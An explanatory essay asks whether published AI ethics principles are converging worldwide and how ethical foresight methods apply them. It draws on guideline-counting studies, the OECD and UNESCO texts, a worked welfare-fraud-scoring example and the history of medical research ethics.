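# Whether ethical principles for AI are converging worldwide, and how foresight methods apply them

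## What it means for principles to converge and for ethical risks to be foreseen

Principles of AI ethics are general standards, such as fairness, transparency or respect for privacy, that governments, companies and international bodies publish to guide the people who build and use artificial intelligence. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had published lists of such principles, and many of the lists overlap. Commentators often call this convergence, a word that can mean anything from using the same terms to reaching the same judgments about actual systems. Ethical foresight means working out what moral problems a technology may cause before it causes them. Identifying those problems requires ethical standards, and the published lists are the most convenient source.

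Welfare fraud detection is a good test case for both convergence and foresight. A benefits agency receives more claims than its staff can check, so it acquires a model that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud, and caseworkers investigate the highest-scoring claims. Amsterdam tried such a system, Smart Check, and ended it in September 2023. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes a tool that helped staff decide whether an application deserved investigation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* contrasts it with reviewing applications at random. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and that staff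 make all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A hypothetical agency could use a blunter system, in which a high score does open an investigation.

### From a principle to a decision

This agency cannot work out what to build from the word "fairness" alone. Mittelstadt describes the missing work as translation, in which people turn a principle into mid-level norms, and those norms into low-level requirements that a developer can meet or fail to meet.

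For the fraud system, a norm might define fairness as not investigating honest claimants of one nationality more often than honest claimants of another. A requirement makes the norm checkable. Before launch, the developers must run the model on last year's claims, and the share of honest claimants it flags may not differ between nationalities by more than two percentage points. Suppose the test finds a gap of 1.3 points between nationalities, which is within the limit, but also a gap of 3 points between people with steady wages and people with irregular ones, a comparison the requirement did not call for. The head of the agency must then decide whether to launch the system or hold it back.

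Someone had to choose the two-point limit, and to compare nationalities but not patterns of income, because the idea of fairness does not settle either choice. Mittelstadt argues that each stage requires a new value judgement, made in light of the technology, its setting and local norms, and therefore needs its own justification. Wide support for a principle does not carry over to the norms and requirements that people derive from it, so an official who says that everybody believes in fairness still needs to justify the two-point limit.

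The agency can find out whether a claimant was honest only by investigating. Investigating the flagged claims shows how many honest people the model flagged, but the requirement concerns the share of all honest claimants who were flagged. To estimate the total number of honest claimants, the agency must also investigate a random sample of the claims the model did not flag.

Medical ethics has a well-developed version of this procedure, called principlism. It starts from four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Doctors and ethics committees specify these for each case and balance them where they conflict. The fraud system needs balancing too, because explaining exactly why the model flagged a claimant helps her contest the flag but can also show cheats what to hide. Mittelstadt notes that there is no universally accepted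 ranking of principles to settle which consideration gives way.

### Four levels of agreement

Two governments can agree or disagree about fairness at each step from stating the principle to applying it. They agree in words if both list fairness as a principle, in meaning if they understand it the same way, in rules if they derive the same requirements from it, and in decisions if they would judge the same system the same way.

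Suppose the agency's test produced these results for claimants of two nationalities.

| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 400 | 100 |
| Claims flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Flags that prove right | 240 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 160 of 9,600 (1.7%) | 40 of 9,900 (0.4%) |

Two governments can both read the table correctly and still disagree about whether the system is fair, because they define fairness differently. One requires flags to be equally accurate for both nationalities, and the system meets that standard because six flags in ten prove right for each. The other requires that an honest person's risk of investigation not depend on nationality, and the system fails because that risk is about four times as high for A as for B.

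Better engineering cannot remove this difficulty unless it produces a perfect model. When the underlying rates of fraud differ between groups, a system that makes mistakes cannot equalise the share of flags that prove right, the share of frauds it catches (60 per cent in both groups here) and the share of honest people it flags, so somebody has to choose among them. Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning one with several reasonable but conflicting meanings. Mittelstadt worries that a vague shared word hides such conflicts until someone tries to apply it.

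Even if both governments accept the second meaning, equal risk for honest claimants, their rules can give opposite results for the same system. One government might use the rule from the earlier example, which allows a gap of at most two percentage points, and the system would pass with a gap of 1.3 points. The other might require that no group's risk be more than double another's, and the system would fail badly.

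Adopting the same rule does not guarantee the same decisions either, because rules of this kind nearly always leave some room for judgment. If both governments adopt the stricter rule and allow exceptions where the public benefit is proportionate, one review board may grant an exception for a system that recovers a great deal of money while another refuses it.

Agreement at one level does not depend on agreement at the level above. Two officials may both reject the fraud system, one because it intrudes on privacy and the other because it wastes staff time. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties settle on a practice or a rule but disagree about the reasons for it. Comparing published lists therefore does not show whether governments make the same decisions, because governments with matching lists may reach opposite decisions and governments with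 quite different lists may reject the same systems.

### Likeness and convergence

Two matching lists of ethical principles have converged only if they used to differ. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts policies as converging only if they move identifiably from different starting positions towards a common point over some period. If the groups that wrote two lists held the same views all along, the match gives no reason to expect their remaining disagreements to shrink.

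*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) sets out three fairly exact measures that political scientists have for convergence. The degree of convergence is the fall, between two dates, in the standard deviation, which measures how widely countries spread around their average. Its direction is the shift in that average, up towards stricter rules or down towards laxer ones. Its scope is the number of countries and policies affected, out of all those under study.

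Suppose a researcher rates five countries' rules on welfare-fraud scoring from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a ban), then rates them again ten years later.

| | Marks | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Later: convergence on strict rules | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| Later: convergence on lax rules | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Later: common movement, no convergence | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
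| Later: common movement, divergence | 2, 4, 7, 10, 10 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Countries have not converged in either of the "common movement" cases, even though every country has tightened its rules.

Scope can also conflict with degree. If a treaty brings the three strictest countries to a mark of 9 and leaves the other two at 1 and 3, the three agree completely, but the standard deviation across all five rises from 2.8 to 3.5. Holzinger and Knill allow for this case, in which a subgroup converges on a point far from everyone else.

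These measures have limits that matter for ethics. The direction of convergence is meaningful only where policies vary by degree and people agree which end is stricter. Holzinger and Knill's counterexample is media regulation, where limits on harmful content compete with freedom of information. Fraud control has the same problem, since a country that demands more checks on claimants is strict about public money and lax about privacy. A standard deviation can describe how rules vary, but principles on a list do not come in degrees, so a researcher can do little more than count the lists that contain each one.

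Convergence between written principles does not show that anyone has changed their mind. Holzinger and Knill list several causes of convergence, including emulation, in which governments copy a widely used model because they want to conform. They also warn that a programme's adoption is a poor predictor of its implementation.

Jurisdictions can adopt similar high-level language but differ in how they put it into effect, which Faveri and Bhasin call "divergence within convergence." For example, two countries might each publish a strategy that promises fair AI in public services, but one might then give a regulator the power to halt a fraud-scoring system while the other issues a voluntary checklist. A researcher who studied only the promises would conclude that the two countries were converging.

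### Foreseeing ethical risks

In *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, Floridi and Strait (2020) give that name to a family of methods for anticipating or predicting the ethical issues that a new technology, product or service may raise. A company or agency that foresees a harm can change a feature, redesign the research or cancel the project. Unlike a lawyer, who can check a product against an existing code, an ethicist must first say what would count as harm and how that might change over time. Floridi and Strait regard foresight as only one tool within an ethical review.

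Forecasting aims to say what will happen or how probable it is, for example that the model will flag 5,000 claims next year and that 3,000 of them will prove fraudulent. Foresight usually considers several futures. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, distinguishes possible futures, which could happen, from plausible ones, which have a more than negligible chance of happening, and argues that exploring them is useful even when nobody can predict which will happen. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, written for British civil servants, recommends checking how a policy performs under different scenarios, so that it can work in more than one of them.

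The welfare agency might sketch a future in which caseworkers weigh the score alongside other evidence, and another in which staff with targets to meet accept it without question. In a third, organised fraudsters learn the pattern the model looks for, and it mostly flags people who make mistakes on forms. Even without knowing which future will happen, the agency can see that the pressure of targets deserves attention before launch. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly recommends that ethicists look for discrete hazards and opportunities instead of trying to predict how everything will turn out. These hazards and opportunities are features of a system that make bad or good outcomes more likely under existing institutions.

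Foresight and forecasting overlap more than their definitions suggest. Calling a future plausible already involves a rough judgement of probability, and some methods that Floridi and Strait include, such as prediction markets, are designed to produce a single forecast. The two do differ in how they can be checked. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but if a foresight team warns of a harm and an agency then prevents it, the team can't point to the harm as evidence that the warning was right.

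The case for foresight rests largely on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow", according to the original statement, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

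The fraud system illustrates both halves of the dilemma. Before launch, a developer can remove a variable from the model in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows that it will lead investigators to target people with irregular earnings. Three years later, the records show the problem, but the system is harder to change because the agency has let go the staff who selected claims by hand and the finance ministry has included the expected savings in its budget. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

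Foresight tries to supply some of the missing knowledge early, while change is still easy. Brey acknowledges that the ethicist then has little data and a great deal of uncertainty. Collingridge instead put much of the effort into making mistakes easier to reverse. Genus and Stirling list remedies that include keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. An agency that kept selecting some claims at random would be following this advice, because it could compare the model with the old method and would still know how to go back.

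### Where the lists come in

Foresight methods use ethical principles in two ways. In Brey's account, analysts compare the futures they have sketched with the principles, often using a checklist, then flag apparent conflicts and weigh them against one another. Analysts can also start from the principles and explore only futures in which, say, privacy is at stake, so that the principles shape which futures they imagine.

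So teams with different lists can find different risks. Floridi and Strait observe that checklists may vary widely with the moral framework behind them, and that starting from conservative, European or Christian values may change both the entries and their interpretation. A team whose list contains privacy, fairness and transparency will ask whether the fraud system should read bank records and whether claimants can see their scores. A team whose list also contains family and community may notice that scoring whole households gives relatives a reason to inform on each other. Both teams may flag the use of bank records but still disagree about it if one ranks care for public money above privacy.

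Identical lists do not remove the problem, because analysts still have to decide what the entries mean. Two teams could have the same checklist, which includes fairness, and the same test results for the two nationalities. A team that checks whether flags are equally reliable finds that 60 per cent of flags are correct for both nationalities, and records no risk. A team that checks how likely honest claimants are to be flagged finds that the likelihood is four times as high for one nationality, and records a risk.

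## The view that the main principles are already shared

The simplest explanation for so many matching lists is that people largely agree. On this view, a software company, a ministry and a trade union all list "fairness" because they all think AI systems should treat people fairly, and they only disagree about how to apply it. Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent lists in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* and called the overlap "impressive and reassuring". Most of the evidence comes from studies like this, in which researchers collect documents and count the principles in them.

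### Counting 84 documents

Most later counts start from *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). The three researchers, based at ETH Zurich, wanted to learn whether a global agreement was emerging. No database of AI guidelines existed, so they built a collection in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed links to such documents, and another 28 through Google searches for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They found 17 more by following references and 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. The documents had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and the journal version, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, adds that the search excluded academic and legal sources.

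One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then used categories from moral philosophy to sort those tags into thirteen groups, and merged two of the groups into others, leaving eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
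| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
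| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first five appear in more than half. Jobin and colleagues call this an emerging convergence, though they found that the documents interpret the shared principles quite differently.

The overlap is harder to dismiss because the documents came from many kinds of organisation. Private companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies 18. The rest came from issuers including universities, charities, professional societies, intergovernmental bodies, a federation of trade unions and a political party. These organisations want different things from AI. A union and a software firm would probably disagree about it more often than they agree, so if both ask for transparency, the request probably doesn't serve only one side's interest.

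The counts may even understate the agreement, because an organisation can leave a principle out of its list without rejecting it. The 84 documents include a statement on AI in radiology, a report on automated driving and ten guidelines for people who build chatbots. Such specialised documents have no particular reason to cover every principle. Thirty-seven of the 84 do not mention privacy, but probably few of their authors oppose it.

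### Other samples, similar lists

Floridi and Cowls used far fewer documents, each of which had to be recent, concern AI and society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation with at least national scope. They selected six, containing 47 principles in total, and sorted all the principles under five headings. Four headings are the principles of medical ethics. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines being able to understand how a system works with knowing who is responsible for how it works. Four of the six documents cover all five headings. The other two, from the engineers' association IEEE and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, miss three headings between them.

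A third comparison found still more overlap. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fjeld and colleagues (2020) grouped the principles in 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 35 each, and transparency in 34.

Corrêa and colleagues then compiled a much larger collection of 200 documents from 37 countries, using two public inventories and web searches. They identified 17 groups of principles. The five most common were much like those in the earlier studies, but now included reliability and safety, which appeared in 78 per cent of the documents. The order depends somewhat on the type of author. Governments mention transparency most often, companies reliability, and civil society organisations fairness, each in nearly nine out of ten of their documents.

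Corrêa and colleagues also found that only four of the 200 documents (2 per cent) contained practical means of applying the principles, such as self-assessment surveys or software for reducing bias. Only nine (4.5 per cent) proposed binding rules. Companies and charities cannot make law, but even among the 48 documents produced by governments, only those nine proposed such rules.

Someone who thinks the principles are shared can accept all this and attribute it to timing. Corrêa and colleagues cite a similar defence by Seger, who argues that principles are a useful starting point for discussions about regulation. Nearly two thirds of the documents they reviewed date from 2017 to 2019, before most governments had tried to legislate. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*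 (2026) names four principles that have carried over into legislation: fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. All four were near the top of the 2019 counts, roughly as one would expect if the early lists recorded a real agreement that lawmakers later acted on.

### Texts that governments have adopted

Two international texts are a different kind of evidence, because governments have formally committed to them. The first is the Recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. It contains five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD revised the text in May 2024.

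According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), the OECD AI Principles were the first intergovernmental document on AI, and all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed them. The G20 based its own AI principles on them, so China, India and Russia have made much the same commitments.

In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its ten principles cover proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, privacy and data protection, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, public awareness and literacy, and governance that involves many parties and adapts over time. They include all five of the leading principles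 from the 2019 count, as well as sustainability, which only 14 of the 84 documents in that count had mentioned.

Golpayegani and colleagues write that 193 countries back the UNESCO text and describe it as the only AI document based on consensus among all recognised countries. That is slightly exaggerated, since the United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. Still, the signatories include nearly all the African, Latin American and Asian governments that rarely appear in the counts of guidelines, and no other evidence for shared principles covers so many countries.

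Neither text is legally binding. Both express a political commitment by governments, and UNESCO asks its members to apply the Recommendation voluntarily, through laws or other measures. Governments have been slower to accept binding obligations. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, and 18 countries and the European Union have signed it, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that none of them had ratified it by March 2026. A government gives up little by endorsing a recommendation, so the 193 signatures are good evidence that no government objects to the wording, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would do if following it meant giving something up.

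### What national strategies contain

A national AI strategy is more revealing because a government uses it to set out its own plans and has to choose its priorities. Faveri and Bhasin published the newest large count of these strategies in August 2026. They searched 205 countries and territories, found that 95 had published a strategy, and coded the 74 strategies they could obtain and read in English. They recorded which of a long list of goals, approaches and principles each strategy contained, and kept the passage that supported each decision.

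"Ethical AI use" appears as a principle in 68 of the 74 strategies. Only support for national AI research is more common, appearing in 71. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that any credible strategy is now expected to include both principles. Building national capacity appears in 61 strategies and becoming a leader in AI in 59. Privacy, transparency and trust appear regularly in strategies of every period, while explainability and reliability became noticeably more frequent after 2020.

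There is much less agreement on other matters. Only 23 strategies include human rights among their goals. Respect for human dignity and diversity and inclusion each appear in fewer than 35. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. So most governments promise ethical AI, but most do not commit to consulting the public about it or passing a law to secure it.

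Faveri and Bhasin coded goals separately from principles, and their list of principles includes upholding rights and freedoms, so a strategy outside the 23 that list human rights as a goal may still mention them as a constraint on how people use AI. They also found that only 15 strategies list national security as a goal, and suggest that governments may deal with it in separate defence plans. Some governments may likewise leave human rights to their constitutions.

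That allowance does not fully explain the gaps, because they recur in other collections. Dignity appeared in 13 of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents and solidarity in six. Corrêa and colleagues found labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness among the least common of their 17 groups. Organisations say more about making a system transparent and safe than about what it may do to workers, the environment or people's standing in society.

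The figure of 68 strategies also describes similarity, whereas convergence means that documents started out different and became more alike. The counts provide little evidence of that change. Organisations released 88 per cent of Jobin and colleagues' documents after 2016, which leaves almost no earlier period for comparison. Faveri and Bhasin cover nine years of strategies, but they counted how many contained each element each year, and those counts rise and fall with the number of strategies published, which was three in 2017, 18 in 2019 and five in 2022. They acknowledge that this can mislead, and that using percentages instead would hardly help because some years had so few strategies.

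Corrêa and colleagues report the clearest sign of change over time. In documents from 2014, fairness, reliability and dignity were the leading principles and transparency was not in the top ten, but by 2018 transparency had become the dominant concern. This shared shift in attention does not necessarily mean that views became more alike.

### Whose documents the researchers counted

American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' collection. None of the 84 came from an individual African or South American country, so those continents were represented only through international bodies. Floridi and Cowls point out that all six documents they used came from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with global scope, and that their framework would benefit from other perspectives.

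A larger sample was also geographically uneven. Of Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents, 58 came from the United States, 11 from China, seven from Latin America and one from India. The journal version of *Worldwide AI ethics* includes only one document from Africa. Rather than conclude that people elsewhere have no interest in AI ethics, Corrêa and colleagues suspect that they missed a good deal because of their languages and search methods, and that much of the discussion takes other forms. For example, at least 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have data protection laws, which a search for "AI guidelines" would not find.

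Some organisations and countries also appear more than once in the collections. The 84 documents include three annual reports from the AI Now Institute in New York, two documents each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft, and two editions of the same IEEE guidelines. Faveri and Bhasin counted an updated national strategy as a separate one, so their 74 strategies do not represent 74 different countries.

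The skew toward rich countries was a serious objection in 2019, since a count dominated by them could hardly establish a global agreement. Faveri and Bhasin's sample has largely answered it for Africa and Asia, because it includes strategies from Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Zambia, Bangladesh and many others, and ethical language is nearly universal there too. Where Corrêa and colleagues could compare continents, they found only small differences. In Asia, for example, the combined principle of doing good and avoiding harm came fifth, in 74 per cent of documents, and accountability fell to sixth, with 70 per cent.

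South America remains poorly covered. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that were not in English. They report excluding 11, but their appendix lists 20 countries' strategies as being in other languages, including those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay.

### Wide and narrow categories

How much agreement researchers find depends heavily on how they group the terms. Suppose three agencies publish lists of principles for their welfare fraud systems. One promises that claimants can appeal, another that it will check its data for bias, and the third that blind people will be able to use its website. Under Jobin and colleagues' scheme, all three lists contain justice and fairness, because that heading covers redress, non-bias and accessibility. A researcher who put each promise in its own category would find no overlap between any two lists.

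*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines about 40,000 files in which programmers give standing instructions to AI coding agents, programs that write and change software on their own. Some 39 per cent of the files contain statements related to ethics. A broad count of principles would record fairness as present in these files. In a sample of about 700 passages that the study examined closely, however, fairness mostly meant accessibility and adapting software to local languages and customs, and no instruction concerned discrimination.

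Floridi and Cowls placed sustainability under beneficence, a heading that applies to nearly all their documents. Jobin and colleagues gave sustainability its own heading and found it in one document out of six. Both choices are defensible, but they make concern for the environment look like part of a consensus in the first study and rare in the second. Even privacy, which sounds well defined, varies in frequency between studies. It appears in 56 per cent of Jobin and colleagues' documents, 77 per cent of those in a smaller review by Hagendorff that Corrêa and colleagues describe, and 97 per cent of Fjeld and colleagues'. Differences in sampling and coding probably account for the spread, but the effects of the two cannot be separated using the published percentages.

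"Ethical AI use", the category behind the figure of 68 strategies, is even broader. It covers ten narrower entries, including privacy, transparency, dignity and inclusion. Two governments could therefore both count as committed to ethical AI without sharing any of the ten, although many do share privacy and transparency.

Finer categories show less overlap. Golpayegani and colleagues coded six documents from international bodies in detail: the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts, a United Nations report, and the European Union's ethics guidelines and AI Act. Of the 75 concepts they identified, 18 appear in all six documents, which is less than a quarter, even though the drafters knew one another's work and the G20 and OECD texts are closely related. But the test is strict, because a concept fails if even one document omits it, and a statute serves a different purpose from a declaration.

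Researchers have to group terms, because near synonyms such as "explainability" and "interpretability" should not be counted as a disagreement. But no level of grouping is the natural one. Wide categories clearly show that organisations worry about the same general areas, but they cannot show that the organisations want the same things done.

### Copying and independent arrival

Matching lists of AI ethics principles are more persuasive evidence of agreement if their authors reached them separately. Many of these authors had read one another's statements, and some had worked on more than one.

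Floridi and Cowls themselves trace one line of influence. AI4People, a European forum that Floridi chaired, used their five principles in its recommendations to the European Commission. The Commission's expert group, which included Floridi, then largely adopted the framework in its guidelines of April 2019. Those guidelines influenced the OECD's Recommendation, which became the basis for the G20's principles. These five texts therefore owe a good deal to one source and are not independent endorsements of the same principles.

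The counts are also not fully independent of one another or of the documents they cover. Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents include all six of Floridi and Cowls's, as well as the expert group's guidelines and the framework in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). Vayena, one of the three researchers who counted the 84, also co-wrote that framework. Corrêa and colleagues' larger collection contains several of the same documents. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, but it means that the successive studies provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

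Borrowing reaches well beyond Europe. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* looks at which guidelines Chinese academics refer to. Of the 110 papers that mentioned any, more than half referred to European ones, 37 to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and only 28 to the Chinese government's. These references don't show that the academics accepted the European guidelines, but they evidently knew them well. Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies match the African Union's strategy more closely than national strategies in Europe or the Nordic-Baltic region match their own regional ones. They suggest that African governments with few AI specialists of their own used the regional text as a template, although they did not test this.

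Authors can also produce similar lists without copying, by reacting to the same events. Corrêa and colleagues point to several that preceded or accompanied the surge of guidelines in 2018. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and news broke that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used people's personal data without consent for political advertising. Anyone who wrote a list that year had reason to include fairness, safety and privacy.

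Organisations can copy principles and still agree with them. A ministry may borrow a list because its officials already held those views, and the delegations at UNESCO had to accept the final wording whoever had drafted it. But copying affects what can be inferred from the counts. If sixty organisations had drawn up the same five principles independently, that would suggest that the principles express something people in very different positions care about, whereas if most of them worked from the same three or four texts, the count mainly measures how influential those texts were. A researcher could begin to distinguish these cases by dating each document and comparing its wording with that of earlier ones. Faveri and Bhasin come closest to doing this with their year-by-year record, but they leave the causes to future research.

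## The view that AI ethics will converge as medical and research ethics did

AI ethics has too short a history to show whether its lists are growing more alike, but medical ethics has a much longer one. In most of the world, a researcher who wants to test a drug on people must now get their consent and have a committee approve the study. Neither rule was common practice in 1945. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski (2022), in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, compare the search for AI principles with the boom in applied ethics late in the twentieth century, when advances in science created a need for a new kind of ethical thinking. Someone who treats that comparison as a forecast could argue as follows:

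1. Medical and research ethics began in disagreement, without common standards.
2. Scandals exposed the harm, and institutions responded with principles that most of the world came to share.
3. AI ethics is at an earlier stage of the same path.
4. AI ethics will therefore probably converge too.

The lists of AI principles already match in their wording, so the conclusion that AI ethics will converge is informative only if it also covers rules and decisions. Whether the precedent supports this depends on how far medical ethics converged and why.

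### From Nuremberg to UNESCO

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Their judgment set ten conditions for acceptable experiments on people, starting with the subject's voluntary consent, and these became the Nuremberg Code. In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles for medical research that it has since revised eight times. According to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 1975 revision introduced review by independent committees, and later revisions dealt with matters such as placebos, stored tissue and what participants receive after a trial ends.

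Neither text stopped the study that the US Public Health Service had begun in Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1932. Its doctors followed several hundred Black men with syphilis without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The study ended only in 1972, after journalists exposed it. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a commission on research ethics. The commission wrote the Belmont Report of 1978, which rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

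In 1979 the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published the four principles of principlism, which apply to medicine as a whole. The two men were partly reacting against the Hippocratic tradition, in which the doctor judged what was good for the patient. Mittelstadt notes that the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, covered only professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to help and not harm patients.

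Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Respect for autonomy conflicts with beneficence, so a principlist first specifies what autonomy requires, for example that doctors must accept an informed refusal from a competent adult. That rule may settle the case. If the patient is sixteen, the rule doesn't cover her, and the principlist has to balance the two principles by asking how well she understands the refusal and how much the transfusion would help.

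Hallamaa and Kalliokoski report that critics in the 1980s thought this approach often produced more theory instead of dealing with people's actual problems. These critics wanted to start from cases, a method called casuistry. Others objected that nobody can reach a decision from a description of a case without adding at least one value or principle. Bioethicists have since drawn on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to develop ways of adjusting both principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

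In October 2005, UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation. The declaration is not legally binding. Its fifteen principles include human dignity, consent, privacy, justice and the protection of future generations.

Scandals clearly mattered in this history, as the second premise requires. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) traces both bioethics and human rights to public resistance to violence against vulnerable people. The first premise is weaker, because Western doctors before the war largely shared a professional morality that gave patients little say, and reformers had to overturn that consensus before they could establish a new one.

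The order of events is a problem for the third premise. In medicine and research, judges, doctors and legislators made rules about consent and committee review before general principles appeared in 1978 and 1979. Organisations in AI ethics published principles first and have been looking for rules since. AI ethics may still reach the same result.

### Placebos, cloning and the Oviedo Convention

Researchers agree that they should not sacrifice participants' health to science, but they have argued for decades about what this means for placebos. Suppose a company has a new drug for high blood pressure, which existing drugs already treat. It expects the drug to lower pressure by ten points more than a placebo, but only two points more than the best existing drug. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so the comparison with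 the existing drug needs about 25 times as many patients. The placebo trial is far quicker and cheaper, but half its patients go without a treatment that works.

The 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki called for new treatments to be tested against the best current one and accepted placebos where no proven treatment existed. It also promised every participant access, after the trial, to the best treatment it identified. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would not accept either provision. It had long required many foreign trials to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration or local law, whichever protected participants more. The FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced that requirement with "good clinical practice", a standard that includes informed consent and approval by an independent ethics committee.

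The agency's reasons were that good clinical practice sets out in more detail who must do what, and that the World Medical Association could change the Declaration without regard to American law. It also said that the placebo paragraph conflicted with the statutory test for drug trials, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and that access to treatment after a trial was a matter of health policy outside its remit. Several of the 32 comments on the proposal warned that people in developing countries would lose protection. FDA replied that its new standard protected them adequately and that the US government still supported the Declaration's underlying principles.

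A defender of convergence can read this episode as support. FDA (2009) presented the rule as progress in harmonising international standards, since it was consistent with a guideline that regulators and drug companies from the United States, Japan and the European Union had developed together. Under that guideline, researchers should follow principles that originated in the Declaration of Helsinki. The regulators and the doctors' associations therefore shared the principles but wrote different rules. The 2008 change covered drugs and biological products, and in 2013 FDA guidance still used the Declaration's 1983 version as one of its tests for foreign trials of medical devices.

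The doctors' position has since moved closer to the regulators'. Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), researchers may use a placebo even when a proven treatment exists if they have compelling methodological reasons and the participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. A four-week trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure might pass that test, but two ethics committees could still disagree about a six-month trial.

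Governments also failed to turn an agreement about cloning into a treaty. In the early 2000s they were negotiating a ban on reproductive cloning, which is meant to produce a cloned child. Some also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain cells for treating disease. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that delegates voted 80 to 79 in November 2003 to postpone the debate.

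In March 2005 the General Assembly instead voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The two sides differed little about reproductive cloning, according to the United Nations (2005) summary of the debate. Singapore's delegate, who voted against the text, said that there was still unanimity on banning it. Costa Rica saw the declaration as a defence of human dignity, while South Korea argued that therapeutic cloning would reaffirm dignity by relieving suffering. The vote did not divide by region or wealth. Germany, the United States and Ethiopia voted in favour, and France, China and India voted against. Seven months later the UNESCO declaration, which includes dignity among its principles, passed without a vote.

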